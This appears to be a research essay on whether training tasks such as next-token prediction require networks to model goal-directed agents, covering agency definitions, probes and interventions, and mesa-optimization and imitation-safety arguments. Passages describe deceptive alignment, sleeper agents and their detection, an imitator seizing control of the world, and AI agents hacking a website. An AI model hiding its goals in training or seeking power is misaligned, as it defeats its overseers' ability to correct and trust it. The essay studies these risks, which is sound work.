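# Can any useful training task avoid requiring models of goal-directed agents?

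## What would it mean for a training task to require a model of an agent?

Engineers train a neural network by feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve the output's score on some measure. The data and the measure together make up the training task. Much of the data behind the best-known networks records what people have written or done for reasons, such as warning other buyers in a review or trying to win a chess game. A network that predicts such records well may end up holding information about people's goals, and perhaps also the means of working out how to reach them. Other useful tasks concern things without goals, such as tomorrow's air pressure or the folded shape of a protein. Whether a network can learn those tasks without modelling agents, and whether the same is true of theorem proving and programming, matters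 most to researchers who worry about AI systems with aims of their own. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that some prominent researchers have called for systems that are deliberately not agents.

Training tasks differ in where the score comes from. In prediction, the data already contain the right answer. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally describes a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far (strictly, to each token, which is a word or a piece of one). Training compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next. The usual score is log loss. If the network gave that word probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 1 bit, 0.9 gives 0.15 bits and 0.1 gives 3.3 bits. The network's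 guesses don't change the text it is trained on.

Reinforcement learning trains a network with rewards instead of right answers. The network outputs an action, a simulator or the real world responds, and a reward follows, sometimes many steps later, as when a program wins or loses a game of Go. Training then makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Because the reward depends on the effects of the network's actions, training directly favours goal-directed behaviour. Training on prediction does not directly favour such behaviour, and if it produces anything similar, it does so because the data includes the behaviour of agents.

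### Representing a goal, planning, and having a goal

Someone who says that a network "models agents" may mean that it represents an agent's goal, that it plans, or that it pursues a goal of its own. A network trained to predict the moves in records of old chess games can do the first two without the third. Representing that White is trying to checkmate Black helps it predict White's next move. Computing the replies and counter-replies helps it predict a long combination. This is planning, which means working out the consequences of possible future steps and using them to choose the present step or, in this case, to predict it. One move later, the network does all this for Black. It has then represented two opposed goals, and perhaps planned for both players, without pursuing either goal itself.

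Good play alone doesn't show whether a system is planning. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, mention the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which plays at a high level even without the program's tree search. We can find out whether anything like search happens within the network's layers only by looking inside.

Andreas built a small example of a network that represents something about authors but has no outlook of its own. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a network to predict them. A simple classifier recovered the author's type from the network's internal activity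 at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. Without this intervention, 31 percent of the articles it generated were consistent with A, 33 percent were consistent with B, and the rest were consistent only with O. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, since it cannot maintain one view of its toy world across samples. His authors differ in their beliefs rather than their goals, but the same reasoning applies to goals.

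If the network had a goal of its own, its outputs would instead tend to bring about the same outcome across many circumstances, no matter who the text was about.

### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" still needs a definition, and the most influential one, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is based on how observers explain a system. From the physical stance, an observer predicts a system from its constitution and the laws of physics. From the intentional stance, the observer predicts it by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted by Orseau and colleagues). On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. Newton's laws explain why a stone falls in a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "If it is colder than the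 setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, argues that the intentional stance is increasingly useful for predicting AI systems, against the old objection that software cannot have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that another AI agent had given them. It also holds that agency comes in degrees and that "goal" and "belief" do not yet have precise mathematical definitions. There are several serious attempts at such definitions.

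Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They take a record of behaviour and compute how probable it is under a mixture of "device" descriptions, which map inputs directly to outputs, and under a mixture of "agent" descriptions, each of which consists of a goal and a rate of mistakes. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

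where each M is the probability that the mixture assigns to the observed actions. They tried this on a triangle moving about a small grid with four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and the kind of cell in front, while the agents headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture won easily, with a negative log probability of 18.0 against 37.5 for the agents (lower is better). When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agents won by 11.3 to 18.2, which is odds of more than 900 to 1. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon by a route that could have taken 36. Random movement fitted both mixtures badly and came out as a device with probability 0.92. AlphaGo's policy network, by this standard, strongly invites the label "agent", since a mechanical description would be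 an enormous list of weights and "it wants to win at Go" is short. The verdict is relative to the observer, who has to decide which devices and which goals go into the mixtures.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If that probability changed to 0.1 and the mouse learned of it, the mouse would change its policy. Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room,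 but the thermostat together with its designers is one. Most policies from reinforcement learning also don't count as agents once training has ended and their weights no longer change, though the training process that produced them does.

MacDermott and colleagues again start from Dennett, and measure a quantity where Orseau and colleagues weigh two hypotheses. They suppose that a system is optimising some utility function U with some level of competence, and write down the least committal behaviour that fits the supposition. For a single decision d in situation s, that is

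π(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where β can be any number from minus infinity to infinity: 0 means random choice, infinity means always taking the best option, and minus infinity means always taking the worst. They pick the β that predicts the real behaviour best and subtract the score of uniform random guessing. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Frozen policies can score highly, in contrast to Kenton and colleagues' definition. So can a mouse that reliably avoids the cheese, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, given a rich enough choice of utility functions, and for that reason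 MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs would tell us little.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this particular piece of cheese, cheese right now, or not to be hungry. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, a move away from it may be a bluff. To interpret the bluff, each mouse (and the observer) has to model the other's model of it, and the work required grows exponentially. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. I think this is largely right, and that it does little to undermine a question about training tasks.

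A goal-directed agent here is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions to bring about some outcome. A network in training is itself an observer with limited resources, and the test is whether assuming that a system has a goal improves the network's predictions.

### A test for "requires"

MacDermott and colleagues compare predictions that suppose a goal with random guessing. That baseline is too low for deciding what a task requires, because a predictor with no notion of a goal can also beat random guessing. A better comparison is between the best log loss a predictor can reach without tracking any agent's goal and the best it can reach when it tracks goals. If tracking goals makes the best loss appreciably lower, the best score on the task requires an agent model, meaning internal information that represents an agent's goals, beliefs or skill. If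 the two losses are equal, the task is agent-free.

"Best" needs a limit on computation. Any estimate of a goal that a network holds, it has computed from the data in front of it, and for a predictor with unlimited computing power such an estimate adds nothing, since the data already contain whatever the estimate contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's classical theory the encrypted messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans. To a reader who cannot break the code they carry almost none, and decryption creates usable information. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family 𝒱 of predictors that the observer can actually run, and define the predictive entropy of an outcome Y given data X as the lowest average log loss within that family:

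H_𝒱(Y | X) = inf over f in 𝒱 of E[−log f[x](y)].

Predictive 𝒱-information is how much access to X lowers the loss, H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X), where ∅ means no data. If the family 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, it reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

Now let 𝒱 contain all predictors of a certain size, and let 𝒱₀ contain those among them that keep no estimate of any agent's goal. The gain from tracking goals is

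Gain = H_𝒱₀(Y | X) − H_𝒱(Y | X).

It cannot be negative, because a larger family always does at least as well. A related quantity, conditional 𝒱-information, is easier to measure. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, uses it to find how much one variable helps a predictor that already has the others. A researcher can train the same network twice, with and without the agent's true goal as an extra input, and compare the losses. The two quantities can differ greatly.

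A walker on a very long line has a hidden goal far to the left or far to the right, with equal probability. At each step the walker moves towards the goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A predictor that ignores the past can only say fifty-fifty, at a cost of 1 bit per step. A predictor that knows the goal pays

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits.

A predictor that has to infer the goal starts at 1 bit and improves quickly. Each step to the right multiplies the odds that the goal is on the right by nine, and each step to the left divides them by nine. After one step to the right, the goal is on the right with probability 0.9, so the next step goes right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

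| Predictor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Late steps | Total, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Infers the goal from past steps | 1 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 470 |
| Counts past steps | 1 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.469 | 470 |
| Knows the goal from the start | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 469 |

*Average log loss in bits.*

Knowing the goal from the start saves at most 1 bit over a walk of any length, because specifying one of two equally likely goals takes only 1 bit. A network trained with the goal as an input would therefore do almost no better over a thousand steps than one trained without it. The goal still matters to the predictions. The difference is small because the network without the input infers the goal from the walk.

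The row for counting is harder to interpret because counting steps gives exactly the same predictions as inferring a goal. Let d be the number of steps to the right minus the number to the left. The counting rule is "predict right with probability (0.9 · 9ᵈ + 0.1) / (9ᵈ + 1)", which makes no reference to goals. It would work equally well for a leaf in a steady wind of unknown direction. On the open line, tracking a goal therefore gains nothing over counting, even though the walker has a goal.

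This changes if the walker is in a maze, with the map in view. Suppose the walker is in a passage that runs left and right and is a dead end on the right, so reaching a goal on the right requires going left first. A predictor that has counted many steps to the right gives "left" a probability of about 0.1. The walker goes left with probability 0.9, so the predictor's average loss is about 3.0 bits, compared with 0.469 bits for a predictor that knows the destination and computes the route. A predictor could memorise the turns in a single fixed maze, but if every walk takes place in a new maze, the table of turns soon becomes too large for any predictor of realistic size, while the rule "find the destination, then find the shortest way there" stays short. Estimating the destination and computing routes are each of little use here without the other, so a predictor benefits from learning both.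 This is the starting point of the argument that predicting people might teach a network to plan.

The gain can look negligible when averaged over all steps. If detours of this kind make up one step in a thousand, the gain is about 0.0025 bits per step, though a model may still learn to capture it over a long training run. For an aimless walker who goes left or right by coin toss, every predictor has an average loss of at least 1 bit per step, and the gain is exactly zero.

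### Looking inside the network

The gain is a property of the task. A particular network may fail to find the best solution, or may hold information that doesn't improve its score. To learn what information a network holds, researchers examine its activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input.

The simplest instrument is the probe. A researcher collects activations h from many inputs with a known answer, such as whether the walker's goal lay left or right, and trains a small classifier to predict that answer from h. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where the researcher fits W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this disconnect between probe and network a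 main limitation of the approach.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, which trains the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference, called selectivity, is small for a probe powerful enough to memorise arbitrary labels. A separate check runs the whole procedure on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) passed 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised language network, and a simple probe could still tell positive from negative reviews with non-trivial accuracy, because even random layers pass on much of their input. For the walker on the open line, a probe on an untrained network might recover the goal from surviving traces of the past steps,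 so only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of a learned agent model.

Probes presuppose that the researcher knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a much longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and then to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector and λ sets how strongly the training discourages active entries. Each entry of z is a "feature", and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. With luck, one feature turns out to be active just when a character in a story is trying to escape. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of these methods, describe several ways in which this goes wrong. A general feature can fall silent because a more specific one has taken over part of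 its job: a feature for words that start with S may stay inactive on "short" because "short" has a feature to itself. Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points can find substantially different features.

Untrained networks are a problem here too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from networks with random weights can get interpretability scores close to those from fully trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values instead, and performance fell by only 3 to 8 percent when small groups of its features were used as probes. A feature's label, such as "wants to escape", is therefore a hypothesis to test, even when it seems persuasive.

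The test is an intervention: change the activations and watch the output. One version removes information. If w is the direction that a linear probe uses to read the goal, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which deletes whatever h contains along w. If predictions of the walker then get worse, the network was probably using that information. Another version copies the goal-related part of the activations from a walk with a left-hand goal into a walk with a right-hand one, and a third adds a chosen direction to push the output one way. Removing anything at all may do damage, so the comparison should be with the removal of an equal number of random directions, a control that *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) traces to earlier work on probes of this kind. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) sets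 out two further ways to go astray. The removal may be incomplete, so that the network can still recover the property, or it may harm other properties that go along with the intended one.

Probes and interventions, with suitable controls, can support the claim that a network represents a goal and uses it. To show that the network plans, one would also have to decode a later step before the network outputs it, alter that step, and see the present step change to fit. None of this bears on whether the network has a goal of its own. Andreas could switch his network from one author to another, but he had found only a representation of authors. To support the claim that a network has its own goal, one would want outputs that keep steering towards the same outcome when the text, the characters and the available means all change, which is close to Kenton and colleagues' test. In *A Behavioural and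 Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with probes on a language model moving through a grid world. They write that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

### When the search finds nothing

Claims that a task is agent-free will often rest on a failure to find a model of an agent, which is weak evidence that there isn't one. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low probe accuracy that information is "not encoded". The probe may be too simple. Arghal and colleagues, for example, found that their model encoded its map of the grid non-linearly, which a linear probe can miss. The researcher may also have looked in the wrong layer. Interventions can also miss information, because networks often hold it in several places, and when a researcher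 removes one copy the others can sustain the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar warning about their behavioural measure, which is misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include.

How much a negative result should count depends on how often the method detects an agent model that is present. Suppose a method detects an agent model in 90 percent of the networks that have one and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of those that don't. A negative result then divides the odds that an agent model is present by nearly ten. If the detection rate is only 20 percent, the same result lowers the odds by about a sixth. For most searches nobody knows the detection rate, but researchers can measure it by trying the method on networks known to have an agent model.

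Work on "sleeper agents", language models that researchers deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the input, offers a good precedent. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and co-workers built a detector from the average difference in activations between two short, contrasting answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. Neither answer contained the trigger or the bad behaviour, yet the detector ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99 percent of the time. MacDiarmid and co-workers think this worked because the trigger changes the activations by a large amount, along many directions. Sleeper agents are therefore a rather easy case, and an agent model that improves predictions by a few thousandths of a bit might be much harder to detect. A stricter check would use a network of the same design as the one under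 study. To argue that a weather-forecasting network contains no agent model, for example, researchers could train a second copy on data that also include ships, each steering around storms towards a hidden port. If the probe finds the port in the second network and nothing comparable in the original, that is some evidence that the original has no agent model.

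## Why might predicting agents give a network planning and goals?

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines which training tasks are likely to produce a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches over options according to an internal objective. Two paragraphs under the heading "Human modeling" discuss tasks that involve people. Their argument has four steps.

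1. People often act as optimizers, choosing actions for the results they expect.
2. Reasoning about people therefore probably involves reasoning about optimization.
3. A system that can reason about optimization can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize.
4. A network that reuses it is a learned optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues concluded that tasks which gain nothing from modelling humans seemed less likely to produce learned optimizers. They suggested that predicting human behaviour might require running a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives" for choosing one thing over another. Their argument was theoretical and gave no examples, and they expected learned optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They also offered little argument for the step from a network that could reuse its machinery to one that does.

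The passage ends by extending the argument to any data that people produced, whatever the data are about. Modelling humans might give a network a very good prior, or first guess, about what such data contain. For example, a network might be trained to fill in missing parts of photographs. Photographers aim their cameras on purpose, so a face is more likely to be near the middle of the frame than at its edge. But the network can learn this pattern as a plain statistic, without representing anyone's purpose. The extended argument could apply to a great many tasks, but each one still has to be checked to see whether tracking goals lowers the best achievable loss. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, discusses the case for building AI without models of humans.

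### Imitators, predictors and models of authors

A few months earlier, David Krueger made a similar argument about imitation in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger considers a flexible network that favours simple solutions and learns to imitate human decisions. The network should learn a good approximation of the process behind those decisions, which involves planning, but it probably won't learn exactly the right process. For example, a person might plan only a certain number of steps ahead, while the network learns the same kind of planning without that limit. Krueger worries that such a planner would be dangerous because it would pursue things that are useful for almost any purpose. In this argument, the network doesn't have to reuse anything, because it imitates by planning and its output is already an action.

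Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters, and gave reasons for doubt. People's decisions may depend on information the network doesn't have, in which case its solution may look very different from theirs. Small errors of imitation may be harmless. Engineers could also restrict the network to solutions that don't involve planning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that a network trained to predict human text may need more than human ability. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 89 and 97 and multiplies them, but the predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find the 89. Much of the text on the internet poses a similar problem. A scientist writes down the results of an experiment after running it, and the predictor has to guess them beforehand. An author may work on a paragraph for hours, while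 the network has one pass through its layers for each token. When someone makes up nonsense words and ends with "mongo", the predictor has to work out what that particular speaker will say. Giving "mongo" a probability of 20 percent would mean a loss of 2.3 bits, compared with 23.5 bits for guessing five random letters, but it would take an extraordinarily detailed model of the speaker.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Several commenters disputed the comparison because difficulty depends on the score required, and predicting the next word with moderate accuracy may well be easier than functioning as a typical person. This objection doesn't affect the more modest claim that the score keeps rewarding better inference after the network reaches human level. But that claim is about ability and isn't specific to agents. Factoring 8,633, for example,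 takes arithmetic but no model of whoever wrote the text. Yudkowsky's reasoning even counts against part of Hubinger and colleagues' argument. Someone can predict how a flint will chip without behaving like a flint, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if a network trained on such a different task ended up thinking the way humans do.

Andreas makes the milder claim that language models sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text they produce. He describes an author as someone who has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes a text that carries it out. The network is given only the text, but it can predict the rest better if it infers the beliefs, desires and intention behind the beginning. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient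 is that", it helps to estimate what else a person who believes this would believe.

One of Andreas's examples is an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to distinguish positive from negative reviews with 92 percent accuracy, and by fixing its value the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. This only requires the network to represent what an author is trying to convey. Andreas's claim doesn't depend on the network planning or having any attitude to the product.

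### Does predicting a planner require planning?

Board games let researchers measure how much planning adds to prediction. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues added a tree search to the Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online chess games to predict the moves of players in one rating band. The search tried 50 continuations before each prediction and favoured moves that led to good positions. A setting controlled how far the search could shift the prediction from the network's original one. They did the same for Go with a network trained on professional games.

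| Players predicted | Network alone | With search, best setting | With search, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

*Percentage of human moves predicted correctly, from Jacob and colleagues.*

Search improves the predictions, and within chess it helps more with stronger players, who presumably plan further ahead. The gain is small, though, and for the weakest players it hardly exceeds the statistical error of about 0.1. Too much search makes the predictions worse, because it finds good moves that people miss. Search improved playing strength far more than prediction. At some settings, the network with search beat the network alone in more than 90 percent of games while still predicting humans better.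 The comparison probably understates what planning contributes overall, since the networks may already do something like search within their layers, and the experiment measures only what further search adds.

A study of a simpler game seems to point the other way. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, used nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Their hand-built model of human planning, which grows a tree of possible moves and evaluates the positions, predicted 34.9 percent of moves. A plain feedforward network, with no built-in search, predicted 41.7 percent. Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, so the network wasn't looking up stored positions. Some of its advantage came from habits unrelated to planning, such as players' fondness for opening in the upper left corner. It also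 captured people's tendency to block immediate threats, which the planning model often missed because it had discarded the blocking moves too early. The result shows that a designer can get good predictions of planners without building in a planner. It doesn't show that planning is useless for prediction, since a better planning model might have done as well, and a deep network may learn some lookahead of its own.

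Stored regularities can predict behaviour even better when each next choice is scored separately. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models did. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and deleted the instructions that told participants what they were trying to do. Centaur still beat the specialised cognitive models on all four, and did so again when the instructions were replaced with one to answer "J" every time. When it was given only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two.

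Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of the advantage to dependencies between a person's successive choices. If someone tends to repeat or alternate answers, an observer can predict them fairly well without knowing what the answers are for. Centaur did predict better with the full instructions, so it was using some information about the task. Musslick (2025) distinguishes this kind of prediction, where the model predicts each choice from the person's real history, from generating a whole series of choices unaided. A model can predict single choices well and still generate implausible behaviour over a whole series.

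So the second step of the human-modelling argument holds only under certain conditions. A network can predict planners quite well from their habits and other recognisable patterns. Learning to plan helps the network when situations are new, the people it predicts do plan ahead, and training continues long enough for small gains to matter, as with the walkers in mazes that keep changing.

### Whose goal does the planner serve?

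Cohen and Hutter (2025) deny that learning to plan in order to predict people would give a network a dangerous goal. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, their paper in *AI Magazine*, replies to six arguments that a very capable imitator of humans would cause human extinction. The one closest to Hubinger and colleagues' passage comes from Yudkowsky, who holds that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability itself. In this argument, the reasoning routine will then discover that controlling humanity is the best way to reach its ends, and will seek that control.

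Cohen and Hutter answer that such a routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that can send emails and draw on a bank account, the routine returns a series of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails. When the network is predicting a person, the inputs are that person's goal and options, and the network uses the resulting plan to estimate what the person will do next. The routine also needs to reason the way humans do, which Cohen and Hutter describe as a bit lazy and pretty good, rather than search for the best use of every available resource.

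*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that each use a single policy both to act and to understand another player. They play games in which the reward depends on both players' hidden goals, and the policy takes a goal as an input. To choose its own action, an agent runs the policy with its own goal. To understand the other player, it runs the same policy and adjusts the goal until the policy best explains what the other player has done. This is the reverse of the reuse Hubinger and colleagues describe, since it uses machinery for acting to make predictions. It happened because the designers built the system that way and gave each agent a reward. *SocialDreamer* (2026) also separates prediction from planning. One component predicts how people will respond to an action, and rational planning begins only when an agent uses those predictions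 to refine its own proposals towards a goal.

Cohen and Hutter are right that a planning routine does not contain a fixed goal. But their reply is weaker as a description of networks in use, because companies now connect language models to email, code and payment systems, and software carries out the actions that the text describes. This supplies the link missing from the computer-manufacturing example, and the outcome then depends on which goal the network gives its planner.

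### Where the data run out

Krueger's argument requires only that an imitator learn a slightly wrong version of human planning, not that a separate routine take over. Cohen and Hutter restate it as the claim that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". A network might therefore mistake some human actions for optimal ones and later do something no human would, such as seizing control of the world to guarantee X. They reply that the network has to fit all its training data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but like perfect optimizers in a few would be "curiously cumbersome". If a small change to the network's solution explains the data better, they expect an advanced learning algorithm to make that change.

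The reply works where the data contain evidence of the difference. Suppose that people in a maze look at most ten steps ahead, and that the exit is within ten steps in every training maze. A predictor that plans ten steps ahead and one that plans without limit then make identical predictions in training. In a maze whose exit is fifty steps away, the unlimited planner predicts a direct walk to the exit, while the real person wanders. Nothing in training favoured the correct predictor, since a rule without a limit is at least as simple as a rule with one. Adding some larger mazes to the data would distinguish the two predictors. A large body of human text has many examples of people who stop early or settle for something adequate, so Krueger's worry applies most strongly to narrow data and to situations that no human has been in.

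Cohen and Hutter's main positive argument is also weakest in those situations. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction, so an imitator that did both would be imitating people extremely poorly. When Grilo (2024) posted a preprint of the paper on a discussion forum, a commenter objected that no human has ever been able to gain such control. History therefore doesn't show what people would do if they were able to, and some people plainly want all the power they can get. One can answer that a faithful imitator would gain power slowly, as people usually do, but that slowness may also reflect what people can do more than what they want.

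The commenter agreed that imitation is probably safe, but because an imitator would not become powerful enough to do much harm. Yudkowsky's argument makes that reason hard to rely on. Whoever wrote the list of primes never had to factor anything, yet a network that had learned to predict the list perfectly would factor any number a user typed in. A good predictor's text may resemble a human's in style and motive while drawing on abilities the human lacked. The training data contain little evidence of what a person with those abilities would do.

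### Does training have a reason to connect planning to a goal?

Ordinary prediction penalises a goal of the network's own whenever that goal affects the output. For example, the walker on the open line steps towards a hidden goal with probability 0.9. A network might work out the walker's goal but also have a goal of its own, on the right, which shifts its predictions that way. If the walker is heading left, and the shift lowers the network's probability for "left" from 0.9 to 0.8, the average loss rises from 0.469 to 0.522 bits. If the walker is heading right, and the shift raises the probability for "right" from 0.9 to 0.95, the loss rises from 0.469 to 0.499 bits. Log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so a shift in either direction raises the loss, and training acts to remove it.

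There is one goal that prediction does favour, which is to predict well. An early argument of Yudkowsky's, again as Cohen and Hutter present it, is that very good prediction requires decisions about what to compute next, and that a routine making those decisions might see an advantage in acquiring more resources from the outside world. Cohen and Hutter reply that its goal expires as soon as the prediction is made. Until then its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, so the simplest model of their effects ends there too. The routine may know a great deal about the world, since it is helping to predict people, but it would need an additional and unsupported belief that its own choices can change that world. (Another of the six arguments, about predictors that give weight to hypotheses involving alien intelligences, does not depend on human data.)

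A goal that stays hidden during training would escape the penalty. In deceptive alignment, an agent inside the network understands that it is in training, imitates humans well so that training doesn't change its weights, and acts on its own goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples of this involve reinforcement learning. They construct a version for imitators and give two arguments against it. First, the agent would need beliefs about training, deployment and its own continued existence that don't improve its predictions. Second, some part of the network must work out what a human would do. During training, the hidden agent would only approve that part's output every time, which doesn't require an agent. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, would tend to replace the agent with a constant "yes" or use its weights for something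 more useful.

Neither reply is conclusive. Today's training text describes language models, how companies train them and what happens to their outputs, so a network has reasons to represent all of this. Applying it to its own output is a smaller step than the one Cohen and Hutter describe. The second reply works best if the hidden agent and the imitating part have separate weights. If both use the same planning machinery, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, training will maintain that machinery because predictions depend on it. Cohen and Hutter still expect the hidden agent's use of it to decay, just as a network that recognised both pictures and music would gradually lose its ability to recognise music if it were then trained only on pictures. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on the network's design.

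Gradient descent would also have to produce planning and goals through small improvements. Local search may miss a high-scoring solution if the solutions around it score badly, an issue Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. A partly built planner connected to a partly formed goal would probably make the network's predictions worse than if the two weren't connected. I know of no step in the human-modelling argument that explains why training on prediction alone would favour completing them.

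Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it can lead a network to use the planning it learned from predicting agents, and it may need to change the network very little to do so. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model trained only on prediction. It answered 42 percent of a set of mathematics problems correctly. When they fixed the first two tokens of its answer, a full stop with line breaks and then "Okay", it answered 78 percent correctly. A version trained by reinforcement learning answered 75 percent correctly. Their own reinforcement learning runs raised the probability of that opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and otherwise changed the model's predictions fairly little. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout part of the training data, "Chicken" became an effective way to start the model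 reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) likewise finds that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has.

A model can thus learn a reasoning routine from prediction but rarely use it until training rewards its use. The parallel with goals is limited, partly because much of the relevant training data consisted of synthetic reasoning traces, 83 percent of which opened with "Okay", so the model had not learned the routine simply by predicting people. Solving a mathematics problem on request is also very different from pursuing a goal across many situations. And a model may not have learned a routine that it can reuse. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion weights needed a trillion tokens of training before they began to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step.

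Cohen and Hutter claim safety only for imitators, and regard reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term as a serious danger. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), written with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, they treat the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents rather than imitators, with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. They show that if the base model is a Bayesian predictor of some trusted behaviour, the penalty does not reliably control what an advanced agent does.

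## Do networks trained on agents' behaviour represent goals and plans?

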